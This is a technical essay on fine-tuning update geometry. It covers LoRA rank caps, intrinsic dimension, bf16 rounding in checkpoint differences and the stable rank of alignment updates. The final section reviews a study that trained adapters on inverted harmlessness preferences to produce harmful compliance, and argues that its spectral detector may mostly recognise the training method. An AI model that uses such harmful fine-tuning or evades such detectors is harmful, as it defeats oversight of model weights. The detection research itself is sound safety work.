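Recent experiments use much larger models and usually replace the random projection with a very small adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank caps from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA with a cap of 1 matched full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, adapters with low caps kept pace at first but later fell behind, and the lower the cap, the sooner this happened.

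Thinking Machines had expected this from estimating how much information training provides. In reinforcement learning, each scored answer provides roughly one bit, right or wrong, however long the answer is, whereas supervised fine-tuning provides information with every token. Their run on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each could therefore teach the model at most about 320,000 bits. LoRA with a rank cap of one has about 3 million trainable parameters in this model, because every matrix gets its own pair of vectors, and that is more than enough to hold this information.

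Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how much of that room was necessary. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix $W$, keeps the top two directions and trains only how to recombine them:

$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \Big( \sum_i v_i R_i \Big) V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and stay fixed, as do the $R_i$, which are random 2 × 2 matrices. Only the $v_i$ are trained. Many weight matrices can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

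Training just 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn details of the example answers that don't matter for correctness. They note that part of the gap may also come from training on answers that the model did not write.

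Thirteen numbers in a 16-bit format hold 208 bits. The training run scored about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes). Counting one bit per scored answer gives a ceiling hundreds of times higher than what the model needed. It seems unlikely that 208 bits could teach arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their experiments cover only mathematics.

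Chat behaviour may also need few parameters. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, left every weight of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained one vector per layer to add to the model's internal representation. These 36 vectors, about 92,000 numbers in total, produced recognisable assistant behaviour. A version with three vectors per layer worked better and came close to the official instruct model on a simple test, though it often failed to end its turn. The evidence is slight because the test had only 25 short tasks, graded by another language model, and the author's own impression of the runs didn't entirely match the scores.

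Together with the random projection, these methods show how little the number of trainable parameters has to do with rank.

| Update | Trainable parameters in the whole model | Strict rank of each matrix's update |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | at most 2 |
| Random subspace, RoBERTa-Large on MRPC | 207 | full |
| One added vector per layer, Qwen3-4B-Base | 92,000 | 0 |
| LoRA with a cap of one, Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 million | 1 |

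### Safety training with a cap of one

Safety training gives the clearest example of the difference between what a behaviour needs and what an update contains. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) took three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, separately training all weights and using LoRA on the MLP matrices. LoRA with rank capped at one made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and preserved far more of their reasoning ability.

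In the 14-billion-parameter model, the full fine-tuning updates had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers, while the LoRA updates had a stable rank of exactly 1. A researcher who measured only the full fine-tuning updates might have concluded that refusal training needs dozens of directions per matrix.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe the full updates' stable ranks of 40 to 100 as quite high, but they give no noise baseline. By the Marchenko–Pastur formula, random matrices of these shapes would have stable ranks of about 490 to 1,980, so the full updates were already far more concentrated than noise. They also infer that safety alignment is inherently low-rank, but this is true only of each matrix separately. The model has 144 MLP matrices, and a rank-one update to each still has about 2.7 million trainable parameters in total. The safety tests used direct harmful questions and no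 jailbreaks, so rank-one updates may be enough to make the model refuse such questions but not to make its refusals robust.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter with its rank capped at one, and reported a cosine similarity near zero between it and the top direction of a full update. Their formula, as printed, takes the norm of the entry-by-entry product, which is close to zero for most pairs of large matrices, even identical ones, so a near-zero value from this formula doesn't show that the adapter missed the most important part of the full update.

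The angles that Ye and colleagues measured are better evidence. The true cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine of the angle between their output directions times the cosine of the angle between their input directions. Ye and colleagues found that the output directions agreed better than the input directions, which were hard to align. The adapter therefore probably isn't a copy of the top direction. Comparing two full runs with different random seeds would show how much agreement to expect.

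### What the estimate depends on

The choice of cutoff can change the result by a factor of hundreds. Li and colleagues set it at 90% of the final score, but a pretrained model often reaches most of that score before fine-tuning. The cutoff can instead be set at 90% of the improvement. The table applies both cutoffs to Morris and colleagues' averages over six mathematics benchmarks, using only the sizes they tested.

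| Model | Score before training | Score with full fine-tuning | Parameters for 90% of the score | Parameters for 90% of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 252 | 129,024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 13 | 392 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 100,352 | more than 100,352 |

The figure of 129,024 is sensitive to small differences in score. With 504 trainable parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model missed the stricter cutoff by less than half a point, which could easily be noise. A plot of performance against $d$ is therefore more informative than any single number.

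On GSM8K alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% before training and 91.7% after full fine-tuning in the same results. The model already exceeds 90% of the fully fine-tuned score (82.5%) before training, so its intrinsic dimension by the original rule is zero. Its starting score here is 12 points higher than the 76% that Morris and colleagues report for the same model in their main GSM8K experiment. Training thirteen parameters improves the score by 15 points in that experiment and by under 4 points here.

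The metric also matters, because accuracy can stop improving while the loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the training answers, still falls. Thinking Machines used loss for supervised fine-tuning and saw low caps run out of capacity there. An accuracy cutoff could hide such a difference between caps.

The choice of projection determines which solutions training can reach. Adding layer scale factors reduced Aghajanyan and colleagues' estimate of intrinsic dimension on MRPC from 322 to 207 for RoBERTa-Large, and from 2,493 to 1,037 for BERT-Large. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than LoRA on the MLP matrices (0.24 billion).

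Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used a projection in which each trainable parameter is a single randomly chosen weight. In reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, training 1% of the weights matched full fine-tuning. Nearly all of twenty random selections worked, although any two shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. Performance held up down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. TinyLoRA worked with hundreds of trainable parameters on a larger model, so single weights are evidently an inefficient choice of trainable parameter.

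Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by the geometry of the training steps, which they estimate to have about 44 important directions in the smaller model. That may explain why many selections of weights work, but it doesn't predict where they stop working, since the collapse came at about a thousand times as many weights as important directions.

A failed run can also mean that the optimiser missed a solution, so every estimate is an upper bound. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold when they trained 1% of the weights and a thousandfold at 0.05%. With the usual learning rate, they might well have concluded that small selections don't work. The length of training matters too. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks for solving differential equations reached the same loss in a random ten-dimensional subspace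 as with all weights free, but took longer. The choice of optimiser can also affect the result. Adam, a common choice, adapts its step size to each coordinate, so Li and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates changes its path, but not the path of plain gradient descent.

Finally, the result depends on the base model. Within the Qwen2.5 instruct family, larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their best performance on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed about ten times fewer parameters than Llama models, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which is why Thinking Machines chose Llama for their main reinforcement learning experiments. An intrinsic dimension of 13 describes how far one model is from performing one task well, and is a poor measure of the task's complexity.

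### Which baseline fits

The baseline here has to be another training run, since there is no spectrum to compare with a random matrix's. Which run to use depends on the claim.

Random labels are the natural control for a claim that a task has simple structure. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the 50,000 MNIST training images, so that a network could only memorise them, and measured accuracy on the training set. A network that needed 750 parameters for the real labels needed 190,000 for the shuffled ones, or 3.8 per image. For preference tuning, one could swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. If the shuffled data needed about as many parameters as the real data, the count for the real data would mostly reflect how many parameters it takes to memorise the examples.

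Testing whether pretraining made a task easy requires a comparison with an untrained or partly trained network. Aghajanyan and colleagues made this comparison using a series of checkpoints, though they couldn't measure intrinsic dimension for some early ones because even full fine-tuning did no better than guessing the most common answer. A related control changes how well the network's architecture suits the data. When Li and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, the convolutional network's intrinsic dimension rose from 290 to 1,400. The fully connected network's stayed at 750 because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

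For alignment, the most useful baseline is probably a task that the base model can already do, presented in a new format. The number of trainable parameters this task needs estimates how many it takes to learn the format alone. If refusal training needs no more than that, the experiment is little evidence that the model learned anything new about harm. Every such comparison should include the base model's score ($d = 0$).

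### Other quantities with the same name

The matrix-theory version of intrinsic dimension, trace divided by spectral norm, applies only to symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. An update $\Delta W$ is rarely symmetric, but $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$ always meets both conditions. Its trace is the update's energy and its spectral norm is $\sigma_1^2$, so its intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of $\Delta W$, as Ipsen and Saibaba note. This can be computed from the singular values of $\Delta W$ without any training.

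In data analysis, intrinsic dimension means the number of coordinates needed to locate the points in a set. Points along a spiral in three-dimensional space have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the spiral fixes each position, even though a matrix of their coordinates has rank three. Researchers estimate this dimension for datasets and for the internal representations of language models, as in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023). That paper also cites Aghajanyan and colleagues, so you won't always be able to tell from a paper's citations which meaning it uses. It is safer to check what the researchers varied or measured: the number of trainable parameters, the eigenvalues of a matrix, or the positions of data points.

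## Checking the checkpoints: rounding error and the right base model

Every measure so far assumes that $\Delta W$ is known. In practice, researchers compute it by subtracting one released checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from another. The difference is not always the change made by training, because the checkpoints contain rounded numbers and the subtracted checkpoint may not be the one that training started from. Rank measures still give plausible values in both cases.

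### One weight in bf16

Most released models store their weights in bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. For weights between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the gap is $2^{e-7}$, or 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight.

A weight of about 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$, where the gap between available values is $2^{-14}$, about 0.000061. The nearest values are 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071. Suppose the weight starts at 0.010010 and fine-tuning raises it by 0.00002. The nearest value is still 0.010010, so the saved weight does not change and the entry in $\Delta W$ is exactly zero. If fine-tuning raises it by 0.00004, the saved weight is 0.010071 and the entry is 0.000061, about 50% too large. Rounding would distort the same changes less in a weight of about 0.001, because the gap there is eight times smaller.

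Rounding loses much more when the weights stay in bf16 during training, because it happens after every step. The optimiser Adam typically moves each weight by about the learning rate, which in reinforcement learning might be 0.000003. That is a tenth of the distance to the point where our weight would round up, so it rounds back to 0.010010 every time, even after thousands of steps in the same direction. Most training software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32, where the steps add up and 11 of them are enough to change the bf16 value.

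In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured this effect in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) discusses two ways to address this when training without a master copy. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Kahan summation stores the lost remainder in a second 16-bit number and adds it to the next update.

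Altaf discarded a first round of fine-tunes for this reason. Those runs stored their weights in bf16, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. The later runs stored them in fp32, and at most 0.001% were unchanged.

### How rounding adds directions

Rounding also changes the spectrum. Suppose fine-tuning raises every weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by 0.00002. This update has rank one and $\sigma_1 = 0.02$. Suppose also that the starting weights are bf16 values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.015, which is fairly typical of small language models. After saving, the 60% of weights larger than 0.0078 in absolute value are unchanged, and the others have moved by various rounded amounts. The rounding errors depend on the starting weights, so they look like random noise. The Marchenko–Pastur law then gives approximate singular values for the saved update.

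| | Before rounding | After saving in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that are exactly zero | 0% | 60% |
| Largest singular value | 0.0200 | 0.0096 |
| Second-largest singular value | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Threshold count, $t = 0.01$ | 1 | about 850 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 2.7 |

The only real direction has lost half its strength, and rounding has added 999 weak ones, most of which pass the 1% cutoff. *Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (2023) describes the same effect for matrices in general. Converting a matrix from double to single precision can raise its smallest singular value from about $10^{-16}$ to about $10^{-8}$ while barely changing the large ones.

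Stable rank does much better than the threshold count here, but it still almost triples because the weak directions together hold about 63% of the saved update's energy.

### The rounding floor

To separate real directions from rounding, write the saved update as $\Delta W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. Weyl's inequality limits how far $E$ can move any singular value:

$$|\sigma_i(\Delta W + E) - \sigma_i(\Delta W)| \le \|E\|_2$$

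If the true update had only $k$ nonzero singular values, the $(k+1)$-th singular value of the saved update would be at most $\|E\|_2$. Any singular value above that level must come at least partly from training. Altaf calls this level the rounding floor and reports the share of singular values above it.

Computing $E$ exactly would require the unrounded weights, which developers rarely release, so Altaf simulates $E$ by giving every weight in both checkpoints an independent random error of up to half a gap. The floor is the largest singular value of the resulting error matrix. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (2026) also models rounding error as a random matrix and bounds its spectral norm.

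The table compares the simulated floor with the share of entries that are exactly zero for twelve of the thirteen released updates. The simulation does not apply to the other update, the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B, because its base checkpoint is in fp32.

| Update | Size relative to $W$ | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three code and mathematics models | 89–156% | 0.1–0.2% | 100% |
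| Six instruct models | 6–13% | 1.5–3.1% | 91–99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 0.4% | 39% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL stage | 0.3% | 52% | 3% |

The RL stage of OLMo 2 has a threshold count of 92%, but only 3% of its directions are above the floor, so much of that count may be rounding error. Altaf interprets the very low stable ranks of the DPO and RL stages as a few real directions on top of rounding error, and draws no conclusion from them about preference training.

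The true share of real directions is probably higher than 3%, because the simulation overstates rounding error. When a weight barely moves, its two rounding errors are nearly the same and cancel in the difference, but the simulation draws them independently. In the worked example, the simulated floor would be about 0.0022, nearly three times the strongest direction that rounding actually added. This floor would still give the correct count of one real direction.

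The simulated floor is not a strict bound because real rounding errors depend on the update. In the worked example, they include the lost half of the strong direction, which independent errors would not reproduce. The share of zero entries is a useful second check because it requires no simulation.

### Are reinforcement learning updates sparse?

Rounding also affects a well-known finding about which weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released bf16 checkpoints and found that RL had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left 6% to 15% unchanged. They concluded that RL trains only a small subnetwork of the model.

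Later experiments suggest that much of this sparsity comes from bf16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in fp32 and got models that performed identically, with no sparsity in their updates. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate so more changes would be large enough for bf16 to record, and most of the sparsity disappeared. RL usually needs lower learning rates than SFT to stay stable, so more of its changes are too small to record. A sparse difference between two RL checkpoints is therefore mainly evidence that the changes were small.

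Zhu and colleagues argue that RL consistently changes certain regions of each weight matrix more than others, and that bf16 makes the changes look sparse by hiding the small ones elsewhere. They say rounding cannot be the only cause of this sparsity, because the training software accumulates changes in fp32. But a total change of less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values still vanishes when the software saves the model in bf16, which weakens their argument.

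Their better evidence comes from five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's query matrix, of the weights that at least one of two runs changed, both runs changed 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance. In another experiment, they rotated the weights of some layers without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance.

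Rounding could explain part of both results. A change that is rounded away in a large weight can survive in a small one, so two runs from the same base will tend to show changes in the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance. A rotation also alters which weights are small, so it would reduce this kind of overlap too. Repeating the comparison with fp32 checkpoints would help separate the two explanations.

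The published percentages also depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a weight could then double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. They instead count a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 values are identical. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%, so RL updates still looked much sparser.

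Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance again and found that 77% of weights were unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70% in DeepCoder, two RL-trained models. The stricter test had given 54% and 46% for the same models. The tolerance alone probably can't explain such a large difference. In bf16 it matters only for weights below about 0.002, where neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a closely related model, only about one weight in twenty is that small. The two teams may have compared files in different formats.

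Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from the near-full rank of these sparse updates that the few changed weights span almost the whole space available to each matrix. The update in the worked example is also sparse and full-rank, but it had rank one before rounding. Rounding alone can therefore produce a sparse, full-rank update, though real RL updates may well be more complex than this example.

### A base model that was not the base

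Subtracting the wrong base model is a larger error than rounding, and harder to notice. Altaf wanted to measure the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B and first subtracted the obvious choice, the main version of the released base model. To check the base model, one can treat each model's weights as a long vector and compute the cosine between the two vectors. Here it was 0.00 over all 112 matrices, so the two models did not share an initialisation.

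The spectrum did not reveal that these two checkpoints, the same pair used in the comparison with noise, were unrelated. Their difference had nearly the same stable rank as the true SFT update (0.077 against 0.080), so an analysis of the wrong pair would have supported the same conclusions about how concentrated SFT is.

The SFT model's actual base model was the last checkpoint from the third of three mid-training runs (mid-training is the final part of pretraining), which the developers had published as a separate branch. Its cosine similarity to the SFT model was 0.995. Altaf had not confirmed with the developers why the main version differs.

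If the two checkpoints have equal norms, the cosine also gives the relative size of the update:

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W\|_F} = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

A cosine of 0.995 gives an update size of 10%, which agrees with the measured 9.8%. A cosine of zero gives 141%, far too much for an ordinary SFT stage. The first two mid-training runs had a cosine of 0.991 with the SFT model, which corresponds to a size of 13%. Using either as the base would have nearly doubled the energy of the update, and the excess would have come from differences between mid-training runs. When there are several possible parents, it's safer to compute the cosine for all of them than to accept the first one above 0.99.

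### Five checks, in order

1. **Cosine between the checkpoints.** For ordinary post-training it should be at least 0.99, as it was for all the instruct models and OLMo stages that Altaf kept. The code and mathematics models had cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases because they had trained on far more data. For values in that range, the developers' documentation has to settle the parentage.

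2. **Share of zero entries.** Convert both files to bf16 before counting. The true parent of the OLMo SFT model is in fp32, and subtracting it directly gives almost no exact zeros, whatever training did. In the released models, 1% to 3% was normal for an instruct update, and 14% or more accompanied a large loss of directions to rounding.

3. **Size relative to $W$.** The smallest change that bf16 can record is 0.4% to 0.8% of a weight, so an update of around 1% or less needs particular care. An unexpectedly large size, especially one near 141%, is a reason to return to the cosine.

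4. **Arithmetic in fp32.** Convert the original files to fp32 before subtracting them and computing singular values. This cannot restore lost digits, but it avoids adding new errors. A truncation test should also keep the edited weights in fp32. In one of Altaf's experiments, which shrank an update very slightly, saving the result in bf16 erased 88% of the intended change.

5. **Rounding floor.** Simulate the rounding error for each matrix and report the share of singular values above its largest one, next to the threshold count. If most directions fall below the floor, the count says little about training. The better options are then to obtain the developers' fp32 weights or to repeat the fine-tune with an fp32 master copy.

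## Whether alignment training leaves a distinctive rank

Even with the right pair of checkpoints and little rounding error, a low stable rank may be due to the base model, the optimiser, the amount of training or the data, and only the data has anything to do with alignment. Separating these causes requires a matched control, a second fine-tune with the same base model and settings on data without the alignment content.

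### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text. The instruction data were 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. The controls were Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. Every run used the AdamW optimiser with the same learning rate and made three passes over about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2. The table gives the average stable rank of the updates as a fraction of the maximum rank.

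| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code, same number of tokens | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Python code, same number of steps | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random matrices | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In both models, the weight change from instruction tuning has a slightly higher stable rank than the change from training on Wikipedia, whereas an unusually compact change should have a lower one. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the token-matched instruction, Wikipedia and code runs differ by less than 0.005, and all the 95% intervals for the differences include zero.

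On SmolLM2 the differences are small but real. Repeating a run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed the stable rank by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0014 on Qwen. The stable rank for instructions falls between those for Wikipedia and code, so someone with reference runs on SmolLM2 could probably use it to tell the three apart. This would not work on Qwen, where the three stable ranks are nearly equal. The choice of base model affects stable rank much more than the choice of training data, as the two columns of the table show.

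There are two code rows because the code run could not match the instruction run in both tokens and steps. Each training step processes 16 texts, and Python files are long, so the same number of tokens gave only about 700 steps, against about 1,850 for instructions. Altaf ran code again for as many steps as the instruction data, which took 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens. Stable rank rose on both models, moving further from the values for the instruction runs. The near tie between code and instructions on Qwen therefore depended partly on when the code run stopped.

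Wikipedia is the cleaner comparison because it nearly matches the instruction data in steps as well as tokens. However, the model learned only from the answer tokens in the instruction runs, while it learned from every token in the other runs. Alpaca also mostly teaches a model to follow instructions, so these runs provide little evidence about training a model to refuse.

Training on the scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, in every type of matrix and every quarter of the network, even though a model can learn little from that text beyond how often each word occurs. A single direction held 9% of the update's energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. On Qwen, the ordinary Wikipedia run had nearly the same number of steps (1,910 against 1,920) and update size (a Frobenius norm of 12.1 against 12.3), so neither explains the difference.

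To test whether the update simply pushes the model towards frequent tokens, Altaf took the top output direction of each down matrix in Qwen, worked out which tokens it would make more likely, and correlated that with the tokens' frequencies. In the last third of the network, the average correlation was 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code. A push towards frequent tokens therefore seems to be a common effect of fine-tuning, and the concentration remains unexplained. The evidence for the concentration also comes from only one run per model.

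Another possible explanation is the way gradients add up over training. A component of the gradient that points the same way at every step grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, while one that changes sign at random grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. If both are equally strong within each step, the first ends up about 44 times as strong after 1,900 steps. A model can learn few consistent things from scrambled text, and those few, such as relying less on word order, might come to dominate the update. This is speculation, but comparing gradients from different steps would test it. Whatever the cause, if nonsense text produces the lowest stable rank, a low stable rank is poor evidence of a precise, targeted change.

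### Real preferences and scrambled ones

Instruction data differs from Wikipedia in many ways besides its alignment content. Preference training allows a tighter control, because the preferences can be removed without changing the text. Altaf started from the Qwen instruction model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-ranked answers. For the control, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. Both runs therefore used the same prompts and answers, but the control data had no overall preference to learn.

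| | DPO | DPO, second seed | Half the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 65% | 74% | 51% |
| Stable rank | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Frobenius norm of the update | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

The first real run differs from the control by 0.002, which is slightly more than the two real runs differ from each other but less than 4% of the value. Almost all of the concentration evidently came from running DPO on these texts, whether or not the labels made sense.

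This test would be more convincing if the real runs had learned more. The held-out set had only about 190 pairs, so sampling error alone is about seven points either way. DPO loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ because the model is initially identical to the frozen copy it is compared with. The loss averaged 0.69 and 0.70 over training in the two real runs, so they barely fitted the preferences during training. Stronger preference learning might have a clearer effect on the spectrum. The test also included only one swapped run, on one small model.

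In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) see a closer link between preferences and spectral shape. They trained LoRA adapters with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. In a reference run on Qwen2.5-0.5B with a rank cap of 64, the entropy effective rank fell early, partly recovered and then levelled off. The final spectrum had a few strong directions (the "head") and a long tail of weaker ones. The same pattern appeared in all twelve settings they compared, across Qwen and Llama models.

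All twelve settings use preference training, though, so their agreement can't show that the pattern is specific to it. Altaf also found a few strong directions and a long tail after training on Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the training data, and concluded that preferences need to fit their prompts coherently for the structure to form well. That conclusion is harder to reconcile with the swapped-label result. But the two experiments differ in several ways, including the use of LoRA in one and full fine-tuning in the other, and corrupting the link between prompts and preferences may have a larger effect than swapping two answers to the same prompt.

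### Comparing directions

Rank measures ignore the singular vectors, so Altaf also compared the directions of the updates, in two ways.

The first is the overlap between the top 16 output directions of two updates $A$ and $B$. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ are these directions,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{16}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2 .$$

The overlap is 1 if both sets of directions span the same subspace. For random directions, it averages 16 divided by the number of rows, which is 0.018 for a matrix with 896 rows and 0.125 for a key or value matrix with 128 rows. The average over Qwen's matrices is about 0.04.

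The second measure treats each update as one long vector and takes the cosine:

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

The cosine's numerator sums the products of matching entries. Small cosines can be meaningful because the typical size for two random 896 × 896 matrices is only about 1/896, or 0.001.

| Runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Overlap | Signed cosine | Shared training examples |
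|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.080 | 1% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 | none |
| DPO, two seeds | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| DPO and swapped DPO | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
| DPO (second seed) and swapped DPO | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

The data clearly affects the directions. On Qwen, runs on the same kind of data have cosines of 0.08 to 0.19 with each other, while runs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia and code) have cosines of at most 0.006. The contrast is stronger on SmolLM2, at 0.33 to 0.42 against 0.004 or less. Even unrelated runs, however, have an overlap of 0.20 to 0.22 on Qwen, far more than chance. Fine-tuning seems to reuse certain output directions whatever the data, but to combine them differently depending on the data.

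Overlap can't distinguish real preferences from swapped ones. It is 0.28 between the two real runs and 0.27 between a real run and the control, because overlap doesn't depend on sign. For example, the updates $uv^\top$ and $-uv^\top$ have the same output direction, so their overlap is perfect, but they change the model in opposite ways and their cosine is −1.

A simplified picture of DPO shows why this matters here. Let $g_i$ be the change that pair $i$ makes to a weight matrix. Swapping the answers reverses the change, so the two updates are roughly

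$$\Delta W_{\text{real}} \approx \sum_i g_i, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{swapped}} \approx \sum_i s_i\, g_i,$$

where $s_i$ is −1 for a swapped pair and +1 otherwise. The output directions of an update are the eigenvectors of $\Delta W \Delta W^\top$. Each pair contributes $s_i^2\, g_i g_i^\top = g_i g_i^\top$ to this product, with or without the swap. If these terms dominate, both runs end up with similar output directions. The cosine keeps the signs, and a preference that all pairs share adds up in the real run but cancels in the control.

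The second real run is a good reference because it shares 16% of its pairs with both the first real run and the control. Its cosine is 0.084 with the first real run and 0.001 with the control. The shared pairs alone could produce this difference, so it may not reflect the preference signal. If every pair contributed an independent change of equal size, two runs that share 16% of their pairs would have a cosine of 0.16 even with no general preference in common. The cosine with the control would be close to zero because half of the shared pairs would have the opposite sign.

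On the other hand, the two Wikipedia runs share just 1% of their text and still have a cosine of 0.08, so runs can agree with very few shared examples. Altaf also declines to treat the cosine as a measure of preference learning alone. Repeating the real runs on samples with no pairs in common would be an easy way to test whether shared examples contribute to their cosine.

To test how directions affect behaviour, Zhang and colleagues trained two DPO adapters on different mixtures of tasks, one favouring quick extraction and the other step-by-step reasoning. They then combined the top 16 directions of one adapter with the remaining directions of the other. Each mixed model behaved most like the run that supplied its top directions. Both adapters came from the same kind of preference training, so the runs evidently differed in which directions were strong.

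### A classifier for training objectives

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports that spectral features perfectly identify what an adapter learned. This at first appears to contradict the results from the matched fine-tunes.

Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, capped at rank 8 on the query and value matrices. Ten "healthy" adapters came from SFT on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Eight came from DPO with the harmlessness preferences inverted, so that training favoured the more harmful answer, and six from DPO with the helpfulness preferences inverted. Paul made another ten without training, by writing directions associated with a behaviour straight into the adapter's weights, a form of steering. The last four came from an earlier study.

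For each matrix, Paul recorded the update's size, its shape (stable rank, entropy effective rank and similar measures) and its direction (the cosine between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter). A logistic regression on these features separated every tested pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

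Most of this success seems to come from the direction features. Their average coefficient was ten times that of the shape features and thirty times that of the size features, although such ratios mean little unless all the features are on a common scale. In an earlier trial, after 600 steps of harmful training, the average norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the healthy values, even though behaviour differed most at that point. The model's average stable rank alone would not have revealed the harmful training, but the classifier still worked because it used each layer's values separately.

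Another problem is that all the healthy adapters came from SFT, while the harmful ones came from DPO, so a classifier can succeed by recognising DPO. In Altaf's runs, stable rank separates these methods easily: 0.097 for SFT against 0.053 for DPO, with the swapped control at 0.055. The two stages also had different learning rates, lengths and starting points. A detector built on the difference in stable rank would flag the control, which had learned no preference.

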